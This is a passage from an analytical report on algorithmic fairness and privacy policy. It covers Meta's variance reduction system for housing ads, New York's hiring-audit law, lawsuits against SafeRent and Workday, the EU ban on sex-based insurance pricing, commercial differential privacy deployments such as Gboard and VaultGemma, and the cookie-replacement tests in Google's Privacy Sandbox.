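Half of the pairs measured variance by race. VRS reduced it from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 of these pairs, and to below 5% in 15. There was less to correct in the 18 pairs that measured sex, because the variance was under 5% in 15 of them even without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average audience of the VRS ads. This probably understates the variance for those ads a little, but VRS clearly reduced the variance by race by a large amount.

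The ads with VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. An advertiser with a fixed budget pays Meta the same amount either way, so at first VRS mostly hurts the advertiser and the people who never see the ad. Meta loses money only if advertisers respond by spending less. Four of the six comparisons for hair-product ads also showed levelling down, meaning that fewer people in both groups saw the ad with VRS.

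Imana and colleagues also tried making delivery fairer by splitting an ad's budget, and found that this reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. The settlement gave Meta no reason to look for such a method, because its targets ignore costs and the reviewer received no cost data.

The targets have other weaknesses. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. The targets also give a campaign with a million impressions the same weight as one with a thousand. In a sample of political ads that Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. Meta could therefore in theory have met the 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did.

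### Job and credit ads

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that VRS would also apply to US job and credit ads. Researchers can therefore compare the same system with and without a court-ordered target.

Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad under each label, three times each. By their estimate, 42% of the eligible audience was Black.

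| Label on the ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None, so VRS did not apply | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

When the test ad was labeled as a job or credit ad, the variance stayed above the 10% limit that applies to housing ads. This suggests that VRS survived on housing ads but only in a weaker form on job and credit ads. Meta had the technology to meet the limit in all three categories, so it most likely chose looser settings where nobody was checking. However, the test used only one ad, and VRS may work better on typical job ads.

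Lawsuits have since challenged Meta over ads the settlement didn't cover. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads towards Black users and public college ads towards white users. In July 2025, a Washington court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminates by sex, a lawyer involved in the case told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Meta seems to have fixed the category the settlement covered and left others to be challenged case by case.

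According to Imana and colleagues, Meta planned to extend VRS voluntarily to insurance and other financial ads from January 2025. But the plan gives little indication of how strictly Meta would apply the system to them.

### After the court's oversight ended

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports, the latest from the end of 2024. The public therefore has little information about VRS during the settlement's final 18 months, and even less about what has happened since.

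Meta still restricts how advertisers can target ads. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars US advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products from targeting by sex or ZIP code, and generally from targeting by age. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, found that a Meta page about these categories was almost identical on June 28 and August 1. But these rules don't show whether Meta still adjusts bids after the advertiser has chosen an audience, because Meta could weaken VRS without changing them.

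### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. *Pramana* (2026) notes that employers must also notify candidates ten business days in advance. The law does not limit how much bias a tool may have.

The auditor calculates each group's adverse impact ratio relative to the most-selected group. The employer must publish these ratios but can keep using the tool however low they are. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law does not require the employer to act on a disparity. Publishing a low ratio might help a rejected candidate sue under other laws, so an employer with a biased tool has a good reason not to publish.

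The law is also easy to avoid. Employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether an audit should examine only the tool or the whole hiring process, so an employer could audit the part that looks best.

Only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. In a separate study of 391 employers, Lucas Wright and colleagues found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted the required notice. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, since an employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, and an outsider can't tell which.

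New York City officials have done little to look for violations. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), and the city's consumer protection agency has mostly relied on complaints. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

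A cheaper audit might persuade more employers to comply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to automate much of an audit. But more audits would not necessarily lead to fairer tools. Local Law 144 is best seen as a disclosure rule that many employers appear to have ignored, rather than a fairness constraint that failed in competition.

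### Suing the companies that sell scores

Two US cases have targeted companies that supply scores or screening software to many businesses. SafeRent sells landlords scores that predict how reliable a tenant will be. In 2022, Massachusetts renters sued it, arguing that its scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. They also objected that the scores relied on credit history and ignored housing vouchers, through which the government pays much of a tenant's rent.

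SafeRent denied breaking the law but agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords a score for voucher holders unless an outside organisation had validated the score for that group. SafeRent therefore had to give up its entire score for these applicants, a larger loss than a percentage point or two of accuracy. The settlement didn't require it to build a better score.

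A company that withdraws its score doesn't learn whether making it fairer would have reduced its accuracy, and it might not have. If vouchers make tenants more likely to pay their rent, a model that ignores vouchers overestimates the risk of renting to tenants who have them, and taking vouchers into account could make the model both fairer and more accurate.

The other case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used the software. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

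These rulings could matter a great deal, although they neither found that Workday had discriminated nor ordered it to change a model. A supplier that fears paying damages to applicants at thousands of companies has more reason to fix a tool than any one of its customers does, and it can fix the tool for all of them at once.

Proving that a model discriminates is much harder than proving that somebody wrote a discriminatory rule. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a US agency alleged that a tutoring company had programmed its software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. A model trained on thousands of inputs has no such rule in its code, and a rejected applicant is usually told only that they were rejected.

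Workers sued Meta in 2026, claiming that it used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off. They face a similar difficulty, and BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) describes proof as the main obstacle. This fits Shavell's argument that liability works poorly when the people harmed may never sue.

### Europe's ban on pricing insurance by sex

The European Union banned insurers from charging men and women different prices, rather than leaving the matter to individual lawsuits. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, its Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had allowed such pricing. The ban applied to new contracts from December 21, 2012.

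The loss of accuracy depends on how much a customer's sex helps predict risk after an insurer has accounted for everything else. The loss was probably significant for young drivers, because young men have more serious accidents. Suppose young men cost an insurer £1,500 a year on average and young women £900. With equal numbers of each and no other information, the insurer would have to charge everybody £1,200.

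The insurer might recover some of the difference by pricing on occupation. If four-fifths of the people in one occupation are men, the average cost there is £1,380. If four-fifths of the people in another are women, it is £1,020. If the two occupations were the same size and the insurer charged these prices, men would pay £1,308 on average and women £1,092, a gap of £216, or 36% of the original £600. But a woman in the mostly male occupation would pay £1,380, which is £480 more than the average cost for women and £180 more than she would pay if the insurer ignored occupation.

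British insurers seem to have done something like this. The economist Stephen McDonald compared car insurance quotes from before and after the ban and found signs that young drivers in mostly male occupations had started to pay relatively more. This may have been legal, because the European Commission's guidance allowed insurers to use factors correlated with sex as long as they were risk factors in their own right.

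The ban therefore survived in a strict form, because insurers stopped using sex as an input, but it equalised prices less than its supporters might have hoped. Competition did little to undermine the ban because it applied to every insurer in the market. No rival could legally attract young women with a lower price based on their sex. It's also fairly easy to check whether sex is an input, as it is with race in credit models.

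### Does liability change models or paperwork?

LinkedIn's and Meta's constraints differed in cost and in who decided how strict they were. LinkedIn could make its results much more representative with no visible effect on its business, so customer interest was enough reason to adopt the constraint. Under Meta's constraint, advertisers paid about 12% more per person reached. The results for job and credit ads suggest that Meta would not have accepted the stricter limit on housing ads without a court order.

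However, Meta's housing ads are only partly an example of liability. The penalty was tiny, and the settlement worked by setting up something close to a lending examination, with a numerical target, a report every four months and an outside reviewer. Its requirements were more precise than any US lenders faced, since no regulator told lenders how much accuracy to give up. But the settlement covered only one product at one company, and it had an end date.

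Without such terms, there is much less evidence that lawsuits change how a model works. SafeRent changed its practice by no longer scoring one group of applicants, but this did not make its model fairer. In lending, Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts required it to test its models.

This record may understate the effect of liability, because we mostly see the companies that were sued. Others may have fixed or abandoned a biased model to avoid a lawsuit, and they would have had no reason to announce it. The evidence that liability alone mainly produces paperwork is therefore suggestive at best.

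Meta's housing ads no longer have a court-ordered target, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. To test whether Meta still constrains these ads as strictly, researchers could rerun the same hair-product ad with a housing label for $20 a run. If close to 43% of its impressions still go to Black users, the system has survived the end of the court's oversight. If the figure has risen to 55 or 60%, Meta has probably relaxed the system to the level it chose for job and credit ads.

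## Where does differential privacy survive in commercial products?

Differential privacy survives mainly in products that have millions of users and need to learn only what many of them have in common, such as which word usually follows another. Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, is the best-documented example. Its private models did about as well in live tests as the models they replaced, and Google has since strengthened their privacy. Large language models also need to learn rare facts, and the one that Google trained privately from scratch was about five years behind non-private models. Many other products offer protection that is weak or undisclosed.

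### What epsilon measures

Suppose a company runs a calculation M on a database D, and D′ is the same database without one person's data. The calculation includes some randomness, so each database could produce many different results. It is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If epsilon is 0.1, including a person's data can make any result at most 1.1 times as likely. The limit is 2.7 times for an epsilon of 1, and about 3,000 times for an epsilon of 8. The small number δ (delta) is an allowance for cases that break this limit. Google sets it at one in ten billion for Gboard.

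Randomized response is one of the simplest ways to meet the definition of differential privacy. For example, a phone maker wants to know how many of 10,000 users have a certain illness. Each phone reports the truth with 75% probability and the opposite otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone with the illness as from someone without it, so epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

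If 1,000 users have the illness, about 750 of their phones will report "yes", and so will about 2,250 of the other 9,000. That makes 3,000 in all, or 30%. The company knows the odds of a false report, so it can work out the true share:

(30% − 25%) ÷ (75% − 25%) = 10%

It still can't tell whether any particular "yes" is true. The number of false reports varies by chance, so the estimate will typically be off by a little under one percentage point. For n users, the typical error that the noise adds is

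1 ÷ [(e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2)) × √n]

| Epsilon | Chance that a report is true | Typical error with 10,000 users | Typical error with 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 1 | 73% | 1.0 points | 0.10 points |
| 4 | 98% | 0.14 points | 0.014 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 points | 0.002 points |

When epsilon is low, halving it doubles the error, and the company needs four times as many users to make up for it. Large companies therefore lose much less accuracy than small ones for the same protection. At an epsilon of 8, almost every report is true, so the estimate is very accurate but users have little privacy.

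A company can add far less noise if it collects the true answers and randomizes only the total (central differential privacy) than if each user's device randomizes its own answer (local differential privacy). With an epsilon of 1, central noise typically changes the total by about 1.4 people, however many users there are. For 10,000 users, this is an error of 0.014 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the local method. But users then have to trust the company with their real answers.

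Privacy loss accumulates across reports. If a phone sends two reports, each with an epsilon of 1, the total epsilon can be as high as 2. An epsilon therefore means little unless the company states what it covers, such as one report, one day of reports or everything a person ever contributes.

### How private training works

Gboard's language models suggest the next word, finish phrases and rank possible corrections. Google has mostly trained them with federated learning. Each phone downloads the current model, adjusts it to fit what its owner has typed, and sends back the adjustment. Google averages thousands of adjustments, updates the model and starts another round. The typed text stays on the phone, but the finished model could still memorize something unusual that one person typed.

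Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, explain how Google prevents this. An adjustment is a long list of numbers, and its size is the square root of the sum of their squares. Google sets a maximum size C and shrinks any adjustment Δ that exceeds it:

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C ÷ size of Δ)

The maximum for the British English model was 5, so an adjustment of size 20 would shrink to 5, and one of size 3 would stay the same.

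Google adds up the clipped adjustments, then adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise had a standard deviation of 35, seven times the most that any one phone could contribute. If only one person types a phrase, the noise hides its effect. If all 6,500 phones in a round pushed the model in the same direction, they could move the total by 32,500, and the noise would hardly matter.

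Google must also track the total privacy loss, which depends on the noise, the number of rounds each phone joins and how far apart those rounds are. For the next-word models in the 2023 paper, a phone had to wait between two and six days before it could join again.

Using more phones in each training round lets Google add more noise without hurting the model. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones with rounds of 6,500 phones and 13 times as much noise. The average adjustment was about equally noisy in both cases, but the larger rounds hid each phone's contribution much better. On more than three language tasks, the final models were about equally good. The extra privacy mainly required more computing and more participating phones, so a keyboard with few users couldn't use this method.

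### Gboard from 2022 to 2026

In 2020, Google clipped adjustments and added noise when training its Spanish-language model for Spain, without a formal privacy guarantee. A strong guarantee would have required Google to choose phones at random, but it could only use phones that were charging and on an unmetered connection. In 2022, Google trained the model with an epsilon of 8.9 using DP-FTRL, a new algorithm that didn't need random selection. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes this as the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced guarantee.

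Google then reduced the Spanish model's epsilon to 5.37, mainly by making phones wait six days between contributions instead of one. By early 2024, Google had reduced it to 3.42 by switching to an algorithm that chooses the noise more efficiently. The switch didn't require more phones per round.

The number of users strongly affected the privacy guarantee. Google estimated that it could draw on 16.6 million phones for Brazilian Portuguese but only 830,000 for European Portuguese. The Brazilian model reached an epsilon of 0.994 in 2024, with more than 12,000 phones in each round and each phone joining at most twice in 2,000 rounds. The European Portuguese next-word model had the weakest guarantee in the 2023 paper. Across the 30 or more models Google had launched by February 2024, epsilon ranged from 0.994 to 13.69. Xu and Zhang call an epsilon of 1 strong and 10 reasonable, so at least one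 model had a weaker guarantee than they consider reasonable.

In 2023 Google announced that all of Gboard's next-word neural networks had differential privacy guarantees and that every future Gboard language model trained on user data would need one. Google had not yet replaced all its older models, which used federated learning alone. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 it had replaced them all, and every production language model trained on Gboard users' data had a guarantee. The only evidence for these claims is Google's own statements.

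They are also the only evidence on accuracy. The table shows some of the live tests that Xu and colleagues reported in 2023. "Accuracy" is the share of suggestions that matched the word the user then typed.

| Private model | Model it replaced | Change in share of suggestions picked | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Older model based on word counts | +8.3% | +12.5% |
| British English | Older model based on word counts | +3.3% | +7.7% |
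| US English | Neural network without differential privacy | −0.4% | +0.1% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.2% | +0.3% |
| Indian English | Neural network without differential privacy | +0.2% | +0.4% |

The large gains for German and British English come from replacing an outdated kind of model, so they can't be used to estimate how much accuracy is lost to privacy. In the other three comparisons, which are more useful, users were about as likely as before to pick a suggestion, so adopting differential privacy didn't visibly make the product worse. But the old networks may not have been the best Google could have built by 2023. The private models were first trained on public web text, and a non-private model that also had this training might have beaten them. Differential privacy could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat more than these figures suggest.

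That head start also strengthened the privacy guarantees, because the model needed about 1,000 fewer rounds of private training to reach the same accuracy, and fewer rounds mean less privacy loss. Google later replaced the web text with imitation phone conversations written by a large language model. This made next-word accuracy 22.8% higher before private training began, but only slightly higher afterwards. Google has since adopted another noise algorithm, BLT. In tests on four production tasks, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) found that BLT balanced privacy and accuracy better than the widely used method, about matched the best one, and was easier to use.

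Google has now moved training from phones to secure servers. It had already used secure server hardware to find new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages (InfoQ, 2025). *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for training models. Phones upload encrypted training data, which the hardware can decrypt only for programs listed in a public log. Typed text therefore leaves the phone, which the old system was designed to avoid, but Google says its staff can't read it.

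With all the data in one place, Google can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses as far apart as possible, so it needs less noise for the same guarantee. In a live test, the new system trained a model in three weeks instead of two months and used about a third of the old privacy budget, with no clear change in usability. Because the budget is measured on a different scale from epsilon, cutting it to a third lowers epsilon by only a little over 40%.

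The public log lets outside experts check for the first time how Google's servers apply the noise. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. Experts also can't use the log to confirm Google's accuracy results. Even so, Google would now find it harder to weaken Gboard's privacy protections without anybody noticing.

### Apple's noisy reports

Apple usually adds the noise on the phone, so it doesn't see the true reports. Since about 2017 it has used this method to learn which emojis are popular, which new words people type and which websites drain the battery. Only people who agree to share analytics take part.

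In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines reports that Apple's epsilon ranges from 2 a day for the types of health data people track to 16 a day for new words. Some other lists give 8 for new words because Apple states the figure for a single report, and a phone can send two reports a day.

If a user's phone sent both reports every day for a month, the total epsilon could reach 480, which is far too high for a useful privacy guarantee. More careful accounting would give a lower figure. Apple also removes identifiers and mixes reports together, which adds some protection that the figure doesn't include.

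An epsilon of 8 protects Apple's word reports better than it would protect answers in the illness example, because there are many more possible words than possible answers about an illness. With 10,000 possible words, the simplest form of randomized response would send the true word only 23% of the time. Apple could still detect a word that thousands of people had typed, but it couldn't be confident that any single report was true.

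In 2025, Apple described using differential privacy for AI features including Genmoji, which draws a custom emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple asks phones whether a particular fragment of a description has appeared on them, and each phone sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple says it can detect a term only if hundreds of people have used it.

This method doesn't work for whole emails, which are too long and varied. Instead, Apple has a language model write many imitation emails and converts each one into numbers that represent features such as its topic, language and length. A participating phone compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and sends a noisy vote for the closest match. If an imitation email about playing tennis gets many votes, Apple can generate similar ones about other sports and repeat the process. It can then use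 the emails with the most votes to test or train features such as email summaries.

Apple says it doesn't train its main AI models on users' private data. Since Apple has ruled out collecting users' emails, the realistic alternative to noisy votes for the email features is guessing what people write about. Differential privacy should make the product more accurate than guessing would. Apple hasn't published figures to show by how much, and its description gives no epsilon for either feature.

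### Which deployments are diluted?

Companies use much weaker privacy settings than researchers do. In *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, Khavkin and Toch surveyed 32 commercial deployments, 10 government and non-profit deployments, and 81 academic papers. The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic research. They converted the figures to a daily epsilon where possible.

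A company's epsilon can't be compared directly with another's, because they cover different things:

| Product | Epsilon | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard, Brazilian Portuguese | 0.994 | All of a phone's contributions to the model |
| Google Shopping page views | 1 | One user's activity in a day |
| Windows app usage | 1.7 | One user's activity in six hours |
| Microsoft Office reply suggestions | 4 | One user's data over six months |
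| Apple new words | 16 | One user's reports in a day |
| LinkedIn audience statistics | 34.9 | What one analyst can learn about a user in a month |
| Android text selection | "In the hundreds" | Not stated |

The Windows epsilon could add up to almost 7 in a single day, although the stated figure is lower than the one for reply suggestions. LinkedIn's high figure applies only to an analyst who uses the whole monthly allowance of queries, and a single query has an epsilon of 0.15.

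The strength of the protection can also depend on whom the user distrusts. When Gboard looks for new words, each phone's report has an epsilon of 10, so anyone who intercepts it could learn quite a lot. For someone who sees only the combined results, the epsilon is about 0.32. Khavkin and Toch found that companies generally chose higher epsilons when they added noise on the device, where the same protection reduces accuracy more.

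Android's text selection is the clearest candidate for diluted survival. Its epsilon is in the hundreds, which guarantees essentially nothing, since even an epsilon of 100 would let one person's data make a result up to 10^43 times as likely. The system may still protect people in other ways. For instance, Google combines the phones' contributions before looking at them. Ted's list describes LinkedIn's post statistics the same way. Apple's word reports are a less certain case, because they give real protection on a single day but their formal guarantee over a year is very weak.

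Gboard's Brazilian model is much better evidence that differential privacy has fully survived. Its guarantee has an epsilon below 1 and covers everything a phone contributes, and Google had to change how it trained the model to achieve this. The Gboard models with an epsilon above 10 are harder to classify. Tests that try to extract private data suggest that such models leak less than the guarantee's worst case allows, but if so, the protection comes from something other than the guarantee.

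Many companies disclose too little for anyone to judge their use of differential privacy. Google says it uses the technique to show how busy places are on Google Maps, and Microsoft says it does so for statistics that managers see about their teams, but Ted's list has no epsilon for either. Khavkin and Toch found no stated reason for the chosen settings in 8 of the 32 commercial deployments in their survey, and they found no deployment that let users choose their own level of privacy.

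A public registry is meant to improve this. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) describes a prototype that Harvard researchers built with 21 deployments and showed to 16 practitioners. The practitioners liked the idea but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public. In the prototype's design, a company could submit a basic entry without revealing its epsilon.

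Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* reports that the registry is now online and that companies describe their own deployments in it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed hosting the registry, a proposal that OpenDP's *References and resources* described as still under revision in March 2026. Even a complete registry would contain mainly companies' own accounts, so it would be better at exposing weak privacy settings than false claims.

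### Why large language models are different

Google has also trained a whole language model with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) described a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and called it the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. The table compares the model's percentage scores on three standard tests with those of a similar-sized Google model trained normally and of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

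| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues put the gap at roughly five years of progress. Privacy doesn't explain the whole difference, because Gemma 3 is a newer design than the one VaultGemma builds on. But the gap is far larger than any in the Gboard tests, and it remained even though each of VaultGemma's training steps averaged over about 518,000 pieces of text.

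In return, VaultGemma seems to have memorized very little. When the researchers gave it the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data, it did not reproduce the rest of any of them. All the other Gemma models they tested had memorized some text.

VaultGemma's formal guarantee, with an epsilon of at most 2, covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), while Gboard's covers everything a phone contributes. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Even a document that fits in one sequence could therefore have a total epsilon as high as 14.

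The loss was greatest on factual questions, probably because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any single piece of text. This limit suits a keyboard, since Google wants it to ignore phrases that only one person types, but it makes a chatbot worse at answering questions when the relevant fact appears in only one document.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They further trained GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about AI that it had never seen. The model then wrote its own articles on the same topics, and software checked each claim against Wikipedia.

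Before the extra training, 32.9% of the claims were correct. Normal training raised this to 37.7%, but private training with an epsilon of 16 raised it only to 33.8%. With an epsilon of 8, 31.6% of the claims were correct, so the model apparently learned nothing useful about these topics.

Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles, even with an epsilon of 16. Among the articles with better automatic scores, Wikipedia supported 32% of the private model's claims and 54% of the normal model's. The private models often wrote something false in place of what they had failed to learn.

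Companies could miss this problem if they rely on perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. The private models often had better perplexity than the normal ones even though they got more facts wrong. Gboard's tests have less of this weakness because they measure whether people choose the suggested words.

Ted's list includes no leading commercial chatbot, and it seems unlikely that any developer trains one with differential privacy, since a company that had closed such a large gap would have good reason to advertise it. Developers can also reduce memorization without setting a model's performance back five years, although these other methods offer no mathematical guarantee. Google filters some personal information out of its training data, and its non-private Gemma models have memorized less with each generation because of other changes to their design and training.

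Some companies apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning a model on sensitive data. This is cheaper than applying it throughout training, but it doesn't protect any personal information in the web text used for initial training. The same limitation applies to Gboard, where Google treats the web text as public and relies on filters and other safeguards.

### What keeps companies using it

Differential privacy survives in large part because it gives companies access to data. Google reports that adapting small models to how people actually type has improved important measures of its typing products by 3 to 13%. Apple can learn something about people's emails without breaking its promise not to collect them. In such cases, differential privacy can be worth using even if it makes the data less useful.

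Access to data doesn't fully explain Google's use of differential privacy. Federated learning had already let Google train on users' typing without collecting the text, and some of its models worked this way for years with no privacy guarantee before it added differential privacy. Google made differential privacy compulsory only once it could show that private models did about as well as the ones they replaced, and it announced the rule in the same paper as the test results. The rule therefore seems to have come after the loss of accuracy was already small. Google also earns no money directly from keyboard suggestions, so a small loss of accuracy is easier to tolerate there than in the noisy advertising reports it offered marketers.

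Internal rules can still matter, because they keep a team from quietly dropping the protection when it becomes inconvenient. Microsoft limits the epsilon for each user's data to 4 over six months. Its researchers mostly used an epsilon of 3 when they developed the method behind Office's reply suggestions, but the finished product used 4, according to Khavkin and Toch. The rule may be the only reason the product team didn't go higher. Google Trends instead lowered its epsilon, from 6 in tests to 2 for each query in the product, because real searches can be very sensitive.

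There is little evidence that privacy law is a major reason companies adopt differential privacy. Companies cited policy, regulation or ethics for only 4 of the 32 commercial deployments in the survey, and that category includes internal rules such as Microsoft's. They were explaining how they chose epsilon, not why they adopted differential privacy, so the survey may miss some of the law's influence. Khavkin and Toch suggest that the difficulty of complying with privacy law has slowed adoption in healthcare.

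The benefit to a company's reputation is harder to measure. Apple calls privacy a fundamental human right and includes differential privacy in that message. But customers can't see the noise added to their data, and few would know whether an epsilon of 4 gives good protection. A company can therefore get most of the publicity by using differential privacy at any setting, so it has little commercial reason to choose a strong setting or publish a weak one.

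## Why did Google's Privacy Sandbox fail while Apple's tracking limits lasted?

Google and Apple used differential privacy to learn things about people's typing that they had few other ways to learn. Web advertisers, however, already got detailed data about individuals from third-party cookies. Google's Privacy Sandbox offered more private replacements for these cookies in Chrome, but Google never removed the cookies, so few companies needed the replacements. In 2025, Google announced that it would retire most of the replacements. Apple cut iPhone apps off from similar data in 2021 unless the user agreed to tracking, and those limits are still in force.

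Apple's tracking limits seem to have lasted mainly because Apple could remove the old tracking method at little cost to itself. Google would have lost advertising revenue by doing the same, and a competition regulator was checking whether Google's rivals would lose more than Google did.

### How third-party cookies work

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. A first-party cookie belongs to the site the person is visiting and might keep them logged in. A third-party cookie belongs to another company whose code is on the page, often an advertising company.

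Suppose a shoe shop's website and a newspaper's website both use code from the same ad company. When someone visits the shop, the ad company stores a cookie with a unique ID in their browser. When the same person opens the newspaper, the ad company reads the cookie, recognises the browser and bids to show an ad for the shoes. This is called retargeting. If the person then buys the shoes, the cookie also lets the ad company link the purchase to the ad.

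Advertisers pay more to reach someone they recognise. In *The Economics of PEAT*, a talk on private advertising technology, Johnson cites several studies in which an identifier doubled or tripled ad revenue, and two that found smaller effects. But an identifier also lets one ad company follow a person across thousands of sites. Chrome doesn't restrict third-party cookies by default, but Beugin, Barford and McDaniel (2026) note in *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* that Safari, Firefox and Brave do.

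### What the Sandbox offered instead

Google launched the Privacy Sandbox in August 2019, and in January 2020 it said it would end Chrome's support for third-party cookies within two years. The browser would process sensitive data itself and give advertisers only limited information. Three tools handled most of the advertising functions.

Topics replaced a person's browsing history with broad interests. Each week, Chrome sorted the sites they had visited into 469 categories, such as hockey or cats, and picked the top five plus one at random. An ad company could see at most one topic from each of the past three weeks. The company might learn that a newspaper's reader liked hockey, but not which hockey sites they read. The topic was also occasionally false.

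Protected Audience handled retargeting. The shoe shop could ask Chrome to add a visitor to an interest group for its running shoes, and Chrome stored the visitor's groups on their device. When the visitor opened the newspaper's site, Chrome held an auction between ads for those groups and showed the winning ad.

Attribution Reporting measured sales by having Chrome match ads with later purchases and send the advertiser delayed reports with random noise added. The noise matters most when the numbers are small, so small advertisers had the most to lose.

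### What publishers lost in the tests

In early 2024, Google ran an experiment on Chrome users under the oversight of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). A randomly chosen 1% of traffic kept cookies and served as the control group. Another 0.75% lost cookies but got the Sandbox, and 0.25% had neither.

*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) used over 200 million ad impressions from Raptive, which manages advertising for websites, to measure how removing cookies and adopting the Sandbox affected the revenue of more than 5,000 publishers. Removing cookies cut revenue by 29.1%, and the Sandbox recovered 4.2% of that loss. A publisher that earned $100 with cookies would earn $70.90 without them and about $72.12 with the Sandbox.

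The recovery was so small partly because the Sandbox made ads load more slowly. In an earlier version of the calculation, from Johnson's talk, ads that loaded earned $71.76 without cookies and $74.86 with the Sandbox for every $100 earned with cookies. Among those ads, the Sandbox recovered $3.10 of the lost $28.24, or 11%. But about 3.1% of ads in the Sandbox group never loaded and earned nothing. Counting them reduced the $74.86 to $72.54 and the recovery to 2.8%.

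The final version of the study appeared in PNAS in May 2026. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* reports that the study's estimate of the loss from removing cookies is now about 35%, and about 66% in the European Union, but doesn't explain the increase from 29.1%. Both versions are based on about 200 million impressions and show that the Sandbox recovered about 4% of the loss, so the calculation of the loss probably changed, not the experiment. It seems safest to treat the loss as roughly 30 to 35%.

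The Center for Industry Self-Regulation funded the study, and Raptive, which makes its money from advertising, supplied the data. Both might prefer a large estimate, but random assignment left less room for bias than in most studies of this question, and other companies' tests found losses of a similar size. The table compares the results, though the measures differ slightly and some of the recovery figures are calculated from the two losses.

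| Test | Loss without cookies or Sandbox | Loss with Sandbox | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, working paper (revenue) | 29.1% | 27.9% | 4% |
| Index Exchange, an ad marketplace (ad prices) | 36% | 33% | 8% |
| Google AdSense (revenue) | 21% | 18% | 14% |
| Google Ad Manager (revenue) | 34% | 20% | about 40% |

Google (2024) reported the AdSense and Ad Manager results, and MediaPost reported those from Index Exchange. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) also compared ten outside tests. With the Sandbox available, revenue per impression fell by a median of 30%, and losses ranged from about 20% to 50%.

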